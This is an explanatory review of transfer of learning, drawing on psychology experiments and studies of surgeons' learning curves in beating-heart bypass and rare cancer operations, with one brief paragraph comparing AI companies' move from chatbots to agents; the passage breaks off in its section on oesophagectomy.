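# Related and unrelated experience: how far practice at one task prepares people and organisations for another

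## What it means for experience to carry over

Transfer of learning is the effect that experience at one task has on performance at another. Someone who can drive a car learns to drive a truck more quickly, and a speaker of one language finds a related language easier to learn than an unrelated one. Psychologists have run experiments on transfer since the start of the twentieth century, and management researchers have since studied it in workers, hospitals and firms. Transfer matters most when people with long experience at one task must do a new but similar one where mistakes would be serious.

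Heart surgery is a clear example. In a conventional coronary bypass, the surgeon stops the patient's heart, a heart-lung machine takes over the circulation, and the surgeon sews a piece of vein or artery into place so that blood can flow around a blockage. In the late 1990s surgeons began to do the same repair on a beating heart, without the machine. Suppose a surgeon has done 300 bypass operations on stopped hearts and is about to do a first one on a beating heart. How much will the earlier operations help?

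The focal task is the one whose performance is in question, here the beating-heart operation. Focal experience is earlier practice at that same task, and this surgeon has none. Related experience is earlier practice at a different task that shares some steps, tools or knowledge with the focal task, such as the surgeon's 300 stopped-heart operations. Unrelated experience is earlier practice at a task that shares little or nothing with the focal task, such as teaching French in a previous career. The labels depend on both the earlier task and the focal one, so if the surgeon operates on a stopped heart the next day, the same 300 operations count as focal experience.

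The line between related and unrelated experience is a matter of judgement. Kc and Staats (2012), in *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, studied 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts and counted all other cardiac operations, including valve surgery, as related to beating-heart bypass. Another researcher might have used a narrower definition. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, distinguish near transfer, between very similar situations, from far transfer, between situations that look remote from each other, but warn that the two notions "resist precise codification".

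### The learning curve

A learning curve relates the amount of experience gained to a measure of performance, such as cost, speed or error rate. When the outcome is a yes-or-no event, such as a patient's death within 30 days, researchers commonly fit the curve to the odds of the event, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 4 of one surgeon's 100 patients die, the odds of death are 4 to 96, or about 0.042. If 2 of another surgeon's 100 patients die, the odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.020. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.49, so the odds of death are about half as high with the second surgeon. An odds ratio below 1 means that the event is less likely in the group whose odds are the numerator. For rare events, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the risks (here 0.50), but the two differ more as events become common.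 If the surgeons lost 40 and 20 patients per hundred, the ratio of the risks would still be 0.50, but the odds ratio would be 0.375.

The basic model makes the logarithm of the odds fall in a straight line as cases accumulate:

log(odds of a bad outcome) = a + b × (earlier cases)

Here a is the level before any practice, and b is the change with each case, which is negative if practice helps. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, every further case multiplies the odds by the same factor, e to the power b. If b were −0.006, an invented value, one more case would lower the odds by about 0.6%, and 100 cases would multiply them by 0.55. A surgeon who starts with a patient death rate of 4% would reach about 2.2% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 200. Each hundred cases lowers the odds by the same proportion but saves fewer lives than the hundred before, so the curve flattens.

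Giving each kind of experience its own slope puts a value on the surgeon's 300 operations:

log(odds of a bad outcome) = a + b × (focal cases) + c × (related cases)

If b stays at −0.006 and c is −0.002, another invented figure, the 300 stopped-heart operations lower the log-odds by 0.6, as much as 100 beating-heart operations would. Three related cases go with the same improvement as one focal case, so the substitution rate is three. If c were zero, the 300 operations would not help with the new task, and if c were above zero, they would do harm. Kc and Staats fitted an equation of this form to real operations and found that focal practice went with a larger fall in deaths than related practice did. A slope like c measures the average value of a related case but does not identify which part of the old work was useful.

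### Shared steps and shared principles

The oldest theory of what carries over comes from two American psychologists, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901). In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, they trained people at one narrow task and tested them on similar tasks before and after. In one experiment, people practised marking every printed word that contained both an e and an s until they were considerably faster, and were then retested on marking other kinds of words. In another, people estimated the areas of rectangles for a thousand trials or more, learning the true area after each guess. All but one of them improved less on other shapes than on shapes like those they had practised.

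Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where the two tasks have "identical elements". For example, a person who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can judge a triangle's area by comparing it with the remembered rectangle, which is the element the two tasks share. They saw no sign of a general power of attention or observation that practice strengthens for all tasks. Thorndike later tested a popular belief of this kind by comparing pupils who had studied Latin with pupils who had not. As Perkins and Salomon recount, he found that Latin gave no advantage in other subjects.

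On this view, one can estimate how well 300 of the old operations prepare the surgeon for the new one by comparing the steps of the two. Both require sewing a graft onto a coronary artery, so skill with the needle should carry over. The new operation does not use the routines for running the heart-lung machine or the habit of working with its technician. It also requires sewing on a moving surface, which takes dexterity that the old operation did not train.

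People can also carry over an idea between tasks that have no steps in common. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle in which a doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students first read about a general who wanted to take a fortress but could not send his whole army down any one road, because the roads were laid with mines that would explode under a large force. He split the army into small groups and sent them down many roads at once. Of the students who read this story and were told it might help, 76% proposed converging rays, compared with 8% of students who read no story.

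Most of that gain depended on the hint. In another experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a recall test, then tried to solve the ray puzzle. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might be useful, 11 solved it. Only 3 of the 15 who got no hint solved it, although they remembered the story just as well.

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, went on to test whether people do better once they have drawn a general rule out of particular stories. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, extended that work by having students read two stories with the same solution. Of those who wrote down how the stories were alike, 47% solved the puzzle without a hint, compared with 16% of those who read the stories without comparing them, though each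 group had only 19 students. In the next experiment, students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the puzzle, and the advantage disappeared. Only 11% of those who had compared the stories solved it without a hint, and 10% of the others, about the same rate as people who have read nothing. Catrambone and Holyoak got more unprompted solutions, even a week later, by adding a third story, asking pointed questions about what the stories had in common, and rewording the puzzle to bring out the shared feature.

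Perkins and Salomon combine the two accounts. On what they call the low road, familiar cues trigger well-practised responses with little thought, as when someone rents a small truck and finds that the steering wheel and gear shift work much as expected. On the high road, a person works out a principle and looks for places to use it. The shared element can then be very abstract, as with arteries and power lines, which both have to deliver something to every part of a region. The surgeon's skill at stitching can transfer by the low road. A lesson from a bad day in the old operating theatre, such as when to call for help, needs the high road, and the surgeon may remember it but not use it unless something prompts them to see that it applies.

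### Full, incomplete and negative transfer

Transfer is full when earlier experience is worth as much as the same amount of practice at the new task, and incomplete when it helps, but less than that practice would. Transfer is negative, in the strict sense, when earlier experience leaves someone worse at the new task than a comparable person without it.

Some made-up scores out of 100 show why it matters whom a surgeon is compared with. On the beating-heart operation, a newcomer with the same general training but no bypass cases scores 50, and a surgeon with 300 beating-heart cases scores 90. The surgeon with 300 stopped-heart cases scores 90 on the stopped-heart operation. If that surgeon switched to the beating-heart operation, a score of 90 would be full transfer, 70 incomplete transfer and 40 negative transfer. A surgeon who scored 70 would have done about 20 points better than without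 the stopped-heart experience, but a hospital that saw only the 20-point drop from the surgeon's usual score might well blame old habits.

Not everyone uses the strict definition. *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* (Pennings, Landman and Groen, 2025) surveys definitions of negative transfer, including one that applies when people do worse in the new setting than they did in the old. That definition would cover the surgeon who scores 70, along with nearly everyone who changes jobs.

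Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for the US Air Force, measures transfer by comparing two groups of student pilots. One group trains only in the aircraft, and the other trains in a simulator first. If the aircraft-only students need 10 hours in the air to reach the required standard and the simulator students need 5, Payne calls this 50% transfer. That percentage leaves out the time spent in the simulator, so Payne also divides the hours saved in the air by the hours spent in the simulator. Saving five hours in the air after five hours in the simulator gives a ratio of 1.0, and saving the same five hours after ten hours in the simulator would give 0.5. Transfer would be negative if the simulator students needed more than 10 hours in the air.

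Few studies have met this standard and found harm. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen recent studies of negative transfer, most of them in laboratories, and they cite an earlier conclusion that anecdotes are common but convincing experimental evidence is rare. They open with the crash of American Airlines Flight 587, which met turbulence from another aircraft shortly after leaving New York in November 2001. The pilot flying pushed the rudder hard in both directions and overstressed it, and the plane crashed. US accident investigators listed the airline's training programme among the contributing factors, because an unrealistic simulator exercise could have taught pilots to react too aggressively. The training plausibly did harm, but nobody can test whether a pilot without it would have reacted differently on that flight.

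Negative transfer seems most dangerous when two tasks look alike but work differently, because people are tempted to apply the old method. Language learners, for example, carry over the word order of their native language. Perkins and Salomon add that negative transfer usually causes trouble only in the early stages, because learners notice and correct their mistakes. Those early mistakes are more serious in surgery, where they can harm a patient, than in language learning.

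### Why experience is hard to measure outside the laboratory

Experimenters can assign experience at random, but nobody assigns 300 operations that way, so it is hard to separate the effect of practice from differences between the people who got it. The problem can arise even in a laboratory. In one of their 1980 experiments, Gick and Holyoak had students try to solve the general's problem before they saw the ray puzzle. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army, 9 went on to propose converging rays, compared with only 3 of the other 23. Perhaps solving the first problem helped with the second, or perhaps those 22 were better at puzzles, an objection that Gick and Holyoak raised themselves. They still thought practice had played a part, because the class as a whole did better than students who had never seen the general's problem.

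In surgery, the same difficulty arises because doctors refer patients to surgeons with good results, so a high number of cases can be a result of skill as well as a cause of it. Kc and Staats dealt with this by giving each surgeon a separate starting level in the equation, so that the slope measures how a surgeon's results change as their own cases accumulate. This removes the effect of lasting differences in talent, training or reputation. It corrects less well for surgeons who try the new operation, do badly and give it up, because the high case counts then belong to those who learned it quickly.

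Hospitals raise a similar problem. One that does many stopped-heart operations probably does many beating-heart ones too, and has practised nurses and a well-run intensive care unit. Better results that seem to come from related experience may therefore come from the hospital's nursing and intensive care. Estimating a separate starting level for each hospital accounts for whatever stays fixed there. But if every surgeon did exactly three stopped-heart operations for each beating-heart one, no calculation could separate the effects of the two kinds of experience. Researchers need surgeons with different mixes of work, and the Massachusetts surgeons' mixes varied widely.

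Techniques also improve as a surgeon's case count rises, so the effect of better instruments can be mistaken for an improvement in the surgeon's skill. Kc and Staats included a term for each month and year to account for improvements that reached everyone. They also adjusted for patients' age, diabetes and other risks, because a surgeon may choose easier patients for the first few attempts, but they concede that this adjustment "is not perfect".

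Hospitals do not let people with no experience of heart surgery perform it, so the records seldom include anyone like the newcomer who scored 50 in the invented example, and statistics cannot fill that gap. Researchers can compare surgeons with more and less related experience. This usually shows whether more of it goes with better or worse results, but seldom how someone without any would have done.

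AI developers now face the same question as the surgeon. Companies that have made many chatbot releases are now releasing agents, AI systems that use tools and software to carry out multi-step tasks, while a chatbot only answers. How much of what these companies learned from chatbots carries over to agents, and could any of it make the agent releases go worse?

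## Heart surgeons learning to operate on a beating heart

American surgeons began to take up beating-heart bypass in 1998, after training on the operation that stops the heart. Kc and Staats followed the change among their 71 Massachusetts surgeons, using the records of every heart operation in the state from October 1999 to September 2009, which included 6,516 beating-heart bypasses. For each of these bypasses, they counted how many beating-heart and other heart operations the surgeon had done since the records began, and noted whether the patient died in hospital within 30 days. The patients averaged 68 years old, and about 3.5% of them died.

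The Massachusetts records are unusually useful because they start about a year after the new operation appeared and therefore cover most of each surgeon's progress at it. Researchers who measure learning at work often start only after people have done the task many times, when most of the improvement is over.

### What the two operations have in common

Surgeons call the older operation, which uses a heart-lung machine, on-pump, and the newer one, which doesn't, off-pump. In on-pump surgery, a technician called a perfusionist runs the machine, which usually cools the patient's blood to about 29°C. The perfusionist also gives a potassium mixture that stops the heart, and the surgeon restarts it once the graft is in place.

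The newer operation avoids all of this, which spares the patient some risks, including a higher chance of stroke. Besides the sewing itself, both operations require making incisions, preparing a good graft and dealing with rare emergencies. According to *Off-pump or on-pump coronary artery bypass at 30 days*, a stopped heart gives the surgeon a clear view, while operating on a beating heart makes it harder to bypass every blocked vessel and takes longer to learn.

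Kc and Staats also counted other operations as related, such as repairs to valves and to the septum (the wall between the two sides of the heart), but these have much less in common with beating-heart bypass than stopped-heart bypass does. Their figure for related experience is an average over all of these operations, including stopped-heart bypass. If practice at grafting is what helps, a stopped-heart bypass helped more than the average and a valve repair helped less.

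### What a case of each kind was worth

The model is the learning-curve equation with separate slopes for focal and related cases, plus terms for everything else that might affect a patient's chances:

log(odds of death) = patient's risk + surgeon + hospital + date + b × (focal cases) + c × (related cases)

The patient risk term accounts for age, sex, race, diabetes, kidney failure, earlier heart attacks, the number of vessels bypassed and similar factors. The other three terms are fixed effects, which give each surgeon, hospital and month a separate starting level.

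Kc and Staats estimated b, the coefficient on beating-heart operations, at −0.00398 and c, the coefficient on other heart operations, at −0.00094. Dividing b by c gives a substitution rate of about 4.2, so a surgeon needed a little over four other heart operations to match the improvement associated with one beating-heart operation.

After 100 more beating-heart operations (focal cases), the odds of death are multiplied by e to the power −0.398, or 0.67, a fall of about 33%. After 100 more operations of other kinds (related cases), they are multiplied by e to the power −0.094, or 0.91, a fall of about 9%. If a surgeon's patients die at the average rate of 3.5%, 100 more beating-heart operations would lower the rate to 2.4%, or 11 fewer deaths per thousand patients. The same number of other operations would lower it to 3.2%, or 3 fewer deaths per thousand.

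As a rough estimate from these figures, 300 stopped-heart operations lower the odds of a patient's death by about 25% for a surgeon with no beating-heart experience, as much as 71 beating-heart operations would. Each stopped-heart operation helped only a little, but surgeons had done many of them. The 71 surgeons averaged 91 beating-heart and 321 stopped-heart operations over the decade, and the slopes imply that these lowered the odds of death by about 30% and 26% respectively.

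The count of related cases starts in October 1999, so a surgeon who had done a thousand conventional bypasses before then starts at zero, and the fixed effect absorbs the difference. The slope therefore measures the effect of further conventional operations on surgeons who were already expert at them. A surgeon's first 300 conventional operations may well teach more that is useful on a beating heart, but these records cannot show how much.

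The substitution rate also moves around a good deal between versions of the model.

| Version of the model | Focal slope | Related slope | Related cases per focal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | −0.00398 | −0.00094 | 4.2 |
| Without patient risk factors | −0.00394 | −0.00020 | 19.7 |
| With measures of variety added | −0.00387 | −0.00053 | 7.3 |
| With variety, counting only cases at the same hospital | −0.00456 | −0.00058 | 7.9 |

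Leaving out the patient risk factors hardly changes the focal slope, but related experience loses almost four fifths of its effect. Kc and Staats describe their result as robust to this omission, which is fair only for focal experience. The related effect would shrink in this way if surgeons took on sicker patients as their conventional cases accumulated. In that case the adjustment is right to restore the effect, but the size of the related slope still depends on how well a list of diagnoses captures a patient's risk. A range of four to eight, and possibly more, is a safer reading than 4.2.

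The reported margins of error are also too small to believe. The slope for related experience has a standard error of 0.0000036, which would put the slope more than 250 standard errors from zero. The data contain only about 200 deaths, roughly three per surgeon, so the real uncertainty must be dozens of times larger.

In a follow-up study of the same surgeons and patients, *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, Kc, Staats and Gino (2013) allowed for the fact that outcomes for patients of the same surgeon are not independent. They estimated the slope for beating-heart cases at −0.00217, about half the earlier figure, with a standard error of 0.0012. A hundred cases would then lower the odds of death by about 20%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 36% fall to a 2% rise. The two models are not directly comparable, because the follow-up adjusted for a slightly different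 list of factors and did not estimate a slope for related operations. Still, if the effect of beating-heart practice is this hard to estimate, the much smaller effect of related practice must be harder.

Kc and colleagues then separated the patients who survived from those who died. Surgeons' results improved with each success, but after each death among their own patients, the odds of death for later patients were about 19% higher. Deaths among colleagues' patients were associated with better results. Kc and colleagues suggest that people blame their own failures on bad luck and other people's on mistakes, so they study only other people's failures. They concede that they cannot rule out that some surgeons had begun to receive sicker patients in ways the records missed, which would produce the same pattern. Other researchers have since questioned the data in several of Gino's other papers,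 so the online project Many Co-Authors collects information on the sources of data for everything Gino co-wrote. The 2012 paper, in which Gino had no part, also uses the heart records.

### Variety inside each kind of work

Two surgeons with 90 beating-heart operations each may have had quite different practice, one doing only double bypasses and the other a mix of types. Kc and Staats sorted the beating-heart operations into six kinds, mainly by the number of vessels bypassed and whether the surgeon also worked on a valve. They sorted the related operations into four kinds: bypass, valve, bypass and valve together, and septum.

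They measured variety with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use for market concentration. It is the sum of the squared shares of each kind of operation a surgeon does. A surgeon who does only one kind scores 1, and one who does half double and half triple bypasses scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An even spread over four kinds scores 0.25 and over six scores 0.17, so a lower score means a more varied practice.

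Kc and Staats report that some variety within the beating-heart operation was associated with fewer deaths, but too much was associated with more. The pattern was the opposite for related operations, where surgeons did worst with a moderate amount of variety and better with very little or a great deal.

The curves Kc and Staats fitted support only half of each statement. For beating-heart operations, risk is lowest at a score of 0.19, which is almost as varied as six kinds allow. A surgeon who spread cases perfectly evenly would be past that point, but the odds of death would be less than 0.1% higher. Less variety makes a larger difference, with odds about 10% higher at 0.5 than at the average score of 0.28. For related operations, risk is highest at 0.35. From there, moving to the most varied practice possible lowers the odds by about 2%, while moving to a single kind of operation roughly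 halves them. When Kc and Staats added experience at other hospitals to the model, both turning points moved outside the range of possible scores.

The better-supported finding is simpler than the one the paper states. Variety within the focal operation was associated with better results, and variety among the other operations was associated with worse ones. The way variety is scored may explain part of the first association, because every surgeon scores 1 after a single case and the score tends to fall as cases build up. Some of the apparent benefit of variety could therefore come from ordinary practice that the straight-line term doesn't capture.

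Kc and Staats attribute the contrast to what a surgeon has to keep in mind. Once surgeons can operate without the machine, doing different versions of the operation helps them refine it. On a double bypass, for instance, they learn to combine steps instead of going through the whole sequence twice. But if too many things change at once, they cannot tell which change affected the result.

Switching between different operations makes the work harder because the surgeon must recall the steps of the new task and suppress those of the last one. A cue that two operations share can also set off the wrong routine. The more kinds of related operation a surgeon does, the more routines there are to suppress. Kc and Staats explain the slight recovery in performance among surgeons with the most varied experience by suggesting that people who switch often enough may learn to manage their routines as a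 set.

All of this comes from laboratory studies of simpler tasks. Hospital records list the operation, the surgeon and the outcome, so nobody observed a routine going wrong. Kc and Staats leave the question of which parts of a related operation help to future work.

Avgerinos and Gokpinar (2018), in *Task Variety in Professional Service Work*, studied how long 3,275 bypass operations took at a private European hospital over seven years. They divided surgeons' other heart operations into those done separately, such as a valve replacement on its own, and those done together with a bypass on the same patient. Surgeons who had done a fifth more separate operations took about 17 minutes longer on later bypasses, which averaged five hours, while those who had done a fifth more combined operations were faster by about the same amount.

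Avgerinos and Gokpinar suggest that surgeons remember two operations done weeks apart as alike, so they borrow a step that does not fit, whereas doing both at once makes the differences clear. The students who compared two stories before tackling the ray puzzle had a similar advantage. Related practice done separately slowed surgeons down, while the Massachusetts surgeons had a small gain in their patients' survival. Both results could be right, because a slower operation is not necessarily a worse one.

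Virginia Tech's *New study finds task switching raises risk in transplant surgeries* (2026) describes research that used registry data to reconstruct the order in which surgeons transplanted kidneys, livers and pancreases. In more than 15% of cases the surgeon had just switched organs, and these switches were associated with higher risk. A liver transplant could make a surgeon's next kidney transplant slightly riskier and still make the surgeon better at kidney transplants in the long run.

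A mixed practice does not seem to harm bypass patients much overall. *Surgeon specialization and operative mortality in United States* separated the effect of specialisation from that of the number of times a surgeon had done a given operation. Specialisation accounted for only 9% of the lower risk of death otherwise credited to volume in bypass surgery, compared with all of it in bladder removal.

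### Experience gained at another hospital

Some of the Massachusetts surgeons worked at more than one hospital, which let Kc and Staats examine whether experience at one hospital carried over to another. They split each surgeon's earlier cases into those at the hospital where the current operation took place and those elsewhere.

Where surgeons had done related operations made little difference. A hundred at the same hospital were associated with about 6% lower odds of death, and a hundred at other hospitals with about 3.5% lower odds. Location made a much larger difference for beating-heart operations. A hundred at the same hospital were associated with 37% lower odds of death, but a hundred at other hospitals were associated with about 53% higher odds.

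Kc and Staats describe that last figure in two ways. They write in their results that focal experience from elsewhere was "not significantly related to improved outcomes", and in their discussion that it was associated with more deaths and "may be harmful". Both can be true, since a harmful slope is not an improvement, but someone who read only the results would think the outside cases had no effect. Their table marks the harmful slope as highly significant.

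It seems fairly safe to conclude that outside cases did not help, and possible that they did harm. The average surgeon had only nine beating-heart cases from elsewhere and at least half had none, so the estimate rests on a minority of surgeons. The slope also falls by half in the fullest model. Surgeons who take a new operation to a second hospital may also differ from those who don't, or may treat sicker patients there.

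Outside experience also went with slower learning at the current hospital. In one version of the model, each beating-heart case elsewhere slightly reduces the benefit of each local case, and that benefit reaches zero after about 61 outside cases, or about 58 in the fullest version. Few surgeons had that many outside cases, so these figures are extrapolations, but the association was in the same direction for related operations.

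Their explanation is that a surgeon's skill with a needle carries over to another hospital, but familiarity with particular nurses, anaesthetists and equipment does not. That familiarity matters most in a new operation, because each team is still working out its own way of doing it. The older operations had well-established routines that were much the same everywhere. A surgeon coming from another hospital may also have habits to unlearn. This is the closest the Massachusetts data come to showing negative transfer. Oddly, it appears for the same operation at a different hospital but not for a different operation at the same hospital.

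Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, found that heart surgeons' results at a hospital benefited more from cases there than from cases elsewhere. *Single- Versus Multicenter Surgeons' Risk-Adjusted Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Procedural Outcomes* found a similar pattern in a much larger set of records, covering 543,403 planned, first-time bypasses in the United States from 2011 to 2014. A quarter of the 2,676 surgeons worked at more than one hospital. At their main hospital, these surgeons had 1.01 patient deaths for every one predicted from the patients' risk factors, compared with 1.17 at their secondary hospitals.

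The same surgeon got worse results at secondary hospitals than at the main one. Working in a less familiar setting would produce that gap, but so would weaker intensive care at the secondary hospitals, and this kind of comparison can't separate these explanations. The Massachusetts model handles this problem somewhat better because it gives each hospital its own starting level.

Neither set of researchers had data on who else was in the room, such as nurses, anaesthetists or assistants, so Kc and Staats's explanation of why experience does not carry over is an inference. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, filled part of this gap. Chen used insurance claims for two heart procedures to count how often the doctor who performed the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. When this shared experience was one standard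 deviation (a measure of its usual spread) higher, 10 to 14% fewer patients died within 30 days. Working with familiar colleagues seems to help, however many operations the surgeon has done.

### Surgeons in other states

The closest comparison from another state does not match the Massachusetts results. *The relation between surgeon volume and outcome* (Glance, Dick and colleagues, 2005) examined 36,930 bypass patients of 181 surgeons in New York in 1998 and 1999. Beating-heart patients were no less likely to die if their surgeon did many such operations. The surgeon's total number of bypasses of both kinds made no difference either, so there was no sign that related experience helped. But busier surgeons had clearly lower death rates for the stopped-heart operation.

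They were surprised because the beating-heart operation is harder. Their data come from the operation's first two years, when few surgeons can have done many. They also compared surgeons with one another instead of following each surgeon over time, so they could easily have missed a gradual improvement. The Massachusetts effect may also be smaller than the 2012 estimate, as the 2013 reanalysis suggests.

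Lapar, Mery and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of surgeon volume on mortality for off-pump coronary artery bypass*, did find a relation between surgeon volume and mortality in a larger sample, 270,230 beating-heart operations from a national American sample for 2003 to 2007. They estimated that the chance of death was about five percentage points lower with the busiest surgeons, compared with three points for the stopped-heart operation, and put the threshold at more than 50 operations a year. They also found that heart failure, kidney failure and other features of the patient mattered much more than the surgeon's volume. Because they measured cases per year, their estimates don't separate the benefit of practice from the tendency of good surgeons to attract patients.

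None of these researchers could assign surgeons to operations at random, and they all used death as the outcome. Death is an incomplete measure, because a surgeon could match colleagues on 30-day deaths and still sew worse grafts. *Off-pump or on-pump coronary artery bypass at 30 days* summarises a randomised trial called ROOBY, in which beating-heart patients did no better than the others at 30 days. After a year, their grafts were more often blocked, and more of them had died, had a heart attack or needed another procedure.

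According to Lapar and colleagues, critics of trials like ROOBY argued that the surgeons had too little experience with beating-heart surgery to test it fairly. This assumes that long practice on stopped hearts had not prepared them well enough. The review *On- or Off-pump Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery. Is the Debate Settling Down?* describes some support for the critics' argument from an analysis of about 2.1 million American bypass patients. Surgeons who did fewer than 19 beating-heart operations a year lost more patients with that method than surgeons lost with the stopped-heart method, while those who did 48 or more lost fewer.

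As of 2012, 86% of American heart surgeons did no beating-heart bypasses or at most 20 a year, according to the medical news site MDedge.

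## Rare cancer operations: can similar operations stand in for the real one?

A surgeon who seldom operates on a beating heart can stop the heart instead. Surgeons have no such alternative when a tumour grows in the head of the pancreas (the wide end, next to the bowel). They have to do a pancreaticoduodenectomy, in which they cut out the head of the pancreas, part of the bile duct and the duodenum (the first stretch of the small bowel), then join the remaining pancreas, the bile duct and the stomach to the bowel lower down. *Current Perioperative Care in Pancreatoduodenectomy* (Giuliani, Perri and colleagues, 2023) puts the death rate at close to 10% in hospitals that do few of these operations. The pancreas leaks fluid afterwards in 5 to 30% of patients, and some leaks are fatal.

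Most surgeons who do a rare cancer operation get little practice at it. Many studies have found that surgeons and hospitals that do more of an operation tend to have better results, a pattern called the volume-outcome relationship. On that basis the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals for employers and other buyers of health care, sets minimum yearly numbers for eleven high-risk operations. According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital should do at least 20 pancreatic cancer operations a year and should give operating rights only to surgeons who do at least 10. For cancer of the oesophagus (the gullet), the numbers are 20 and 7.

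The standards are voluntary, and of more than 2,100 hospitals that Leapfrog surveyed in 2019, only 7.7% met the pancreatic standard and 2.5% met the oesophageal one, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most hospitals not meeting Leapfrog minimum volume standards for high risk surgeries*.

Hospitals count cases partly because they cannot judge surgeons who rarely do an operation by their results. A surgeon who does two pancreaticoduodenectomies a year and loses 4.7% of patients will have about one death every ten years, and a much worse surgeon could easily go five years without one. The same problem affects common operations. In *Association of Surgeon Case Numbers of Pancreaticoduodenectomies vs Related Procedures*, Sheetz, Nuliyalu and colleagues (2020) cite research on bowel removals in which statistical noise made up 86% of the variation between surgeons' complication rates. They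 then asked whether hospitals could also count operations similar to the rare one.

### Surgeons who operate on the liver and pancreas

Sheetz and colleagues used hospital records from New York, Florida, Maryland, Washington, Michigan and New Jersey for 2012 to 2014 to identify 1,028 surgeons who had done at least one pancreaticoduodenectomy. The records covered all of these surgeons' hospital patients, so the researchers could also count the surgeons' other operations. The surgeons had done 7,657 pancreaticoduodenectomies and 17,168 related operations on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, most commonly removals of part of the liver and of the tail of the pancreas. Sheetz and colleagues did not count gallbladder removals as related.

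Only 54 of the 1,028 surgeons did more than 12 pancreaticoduodenectomies a year. After adjustment for patients' age and illnesses and some features of the hospital, 1.8% of their patients died in hospital, compared with 4.7% of the other surgeons' patients. Sheetz and colleagues also tried two other cut-offs, and repeated each comparison adjusting for the number of pancreaticoduodenectomies the hospital did each year.

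| Cut-off (operations a year) | Surgeons above it | Deaths below it | Deaths above it | Odds ratio | Odds ratio with hospital volume in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 102 | 4.9% | 2.2% | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 54 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 36 | 10 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0.57 | 0.89 |

At the lower two cut-offs, the number of operations a surgeon does still matters a good deal after accounting for the hospital's number. At 36 a year, most of the difference disappears, though ten surgeons are too few to show much either way.

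A cut-off of 12 puts very different surgeons in the same group. Among those below it, death rates ran from 1.2% to 8.4%. Sheetz and colleagues divided them into surgeons doing up to 2 a year, 3 to 5, and 6 to 11, and estimated in each group how the patients' risk changed with each related operation. They then worked out how many more related operations would bring the group's rate down to that of the surgeons above the line:

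related operations needed = (log-odds of death now − log-odds at the target) ÷ fall in log-odds per related operation

Surgeons doing one or two a year needed 27 related operations to match the busiest surgeons' death rate. If their own death rate started at 4.7%, the average for all surgeons doing fewer than 12 a year, each related operation would have to lower the odds of death by about 3.6%. Their starting rate was probably higher, which would make the implied effect larger. These surgeons were 10 or 11 operations short of 12, so on this estimate about two and a half related operations made up for each missing one, compared with about four in heart surgery. Surgeons doing 6 to 11 a year needed 10 more related operations to match the busiest surgeons' complication rate of 30.4%.

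The figure of 27 no longer held once Sheetz and colleagues accounted for the hospital's volume. Surgeons doing one or two operations a year then never got their death rate as low as that of the busiest surgeons, however many related operations they did. For surgeons doing 3 to 11 a year, the benefit of related work hardly changed. The most likely reason is that surgeons with large liver practices tend to work in big hospitals, so the hospital's experience would explain much of the apparent benefit of related operations.

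Even without that step, 27 was an extrapolation for most surgeons, because the median number of related operations was 2 and three quarters did 18 or fewer.

The lowest group had less practice than "one or two a year" suggests, because it included surgeons who averaged less than one. The paper gives a median of one pancreaticoduodenectomy a year, with a quarter of surgeons doing six or more, which contradicts its report that 82% averaged two or fewer. The median and the six or more make sense as totals for the three years, which would mean the typical surgeon in the study did the operation once in that time.

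Related operations might add little for a surgeon who rarely does pancreaticoduodenectomies. Nearly half of them were removals of part of the liver or of the pancreas's tail, which do not normally involve joining the pancreas to the bowel, where the dangerous leaks start. Annecchiarico, Loiaco and colleagues (2026), in *Centre Versus Surgeon Volume in Pancreatic Surgery*, make this point about tail removals, which also give no equivalent practice at freeing the head of the pancreas from the large veins behind it. A surgeon who does four pancreaticoduodenectomies a year practises those steps each time and can apply general skill with blood vessels and bleeding from the liver work, while a surgeon who does one every few years has the general skill but hardly ever practises the steps. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory that practice at one task helps with another only through the elements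 they share, although Sheetz and colleagues did not test which elements mattered.

A single number for the value of a related case can mislead. The equation Kc and Staats used for heart surgeons gives a related case the same value however many focal operations the surgeon has done. In the pancreatic data, related cases helped surgeons who already had some direct practice but had little reliable effect for those with almost none.

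Later writers have not always kept this distinction. Giuliani and colleagues write that surgeons who did many related operations but few pancreaticoduodenectomies had outcomes similar to those of surgeons who did more pancreaticoduodenectomies. Annecchiarico and colleagues are closer to the evidence when they say that related experience partly made up for doing a moderate number of pancreaticoduodenectomies, but not for doing extremely few. Sheetz and colleagues are inconsistent. In their discussion they warn against relying on related cases for surgeons who do the actual operation once or twice a year, but they conclude that counting such cases may be useful "especially for surgeons who perform a low volume" of complex operations.

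### Surgeons who remove the oesophagus

Two years earlier, Modrall, Minter and colleagues (2018) had asked the same question about oesophagectomy, the removal of all or part of the oesophagus, in *The Surgeon Volume-outcome Relationship*. They used a national American sample of hospital records covering 26,795 of these operations from 2003 to 2009. Overall, 5.2% of the patients died in hospital. The death rate was 7.7% for surgeons who did few oesophagectomies and 3.8% for those who did many.

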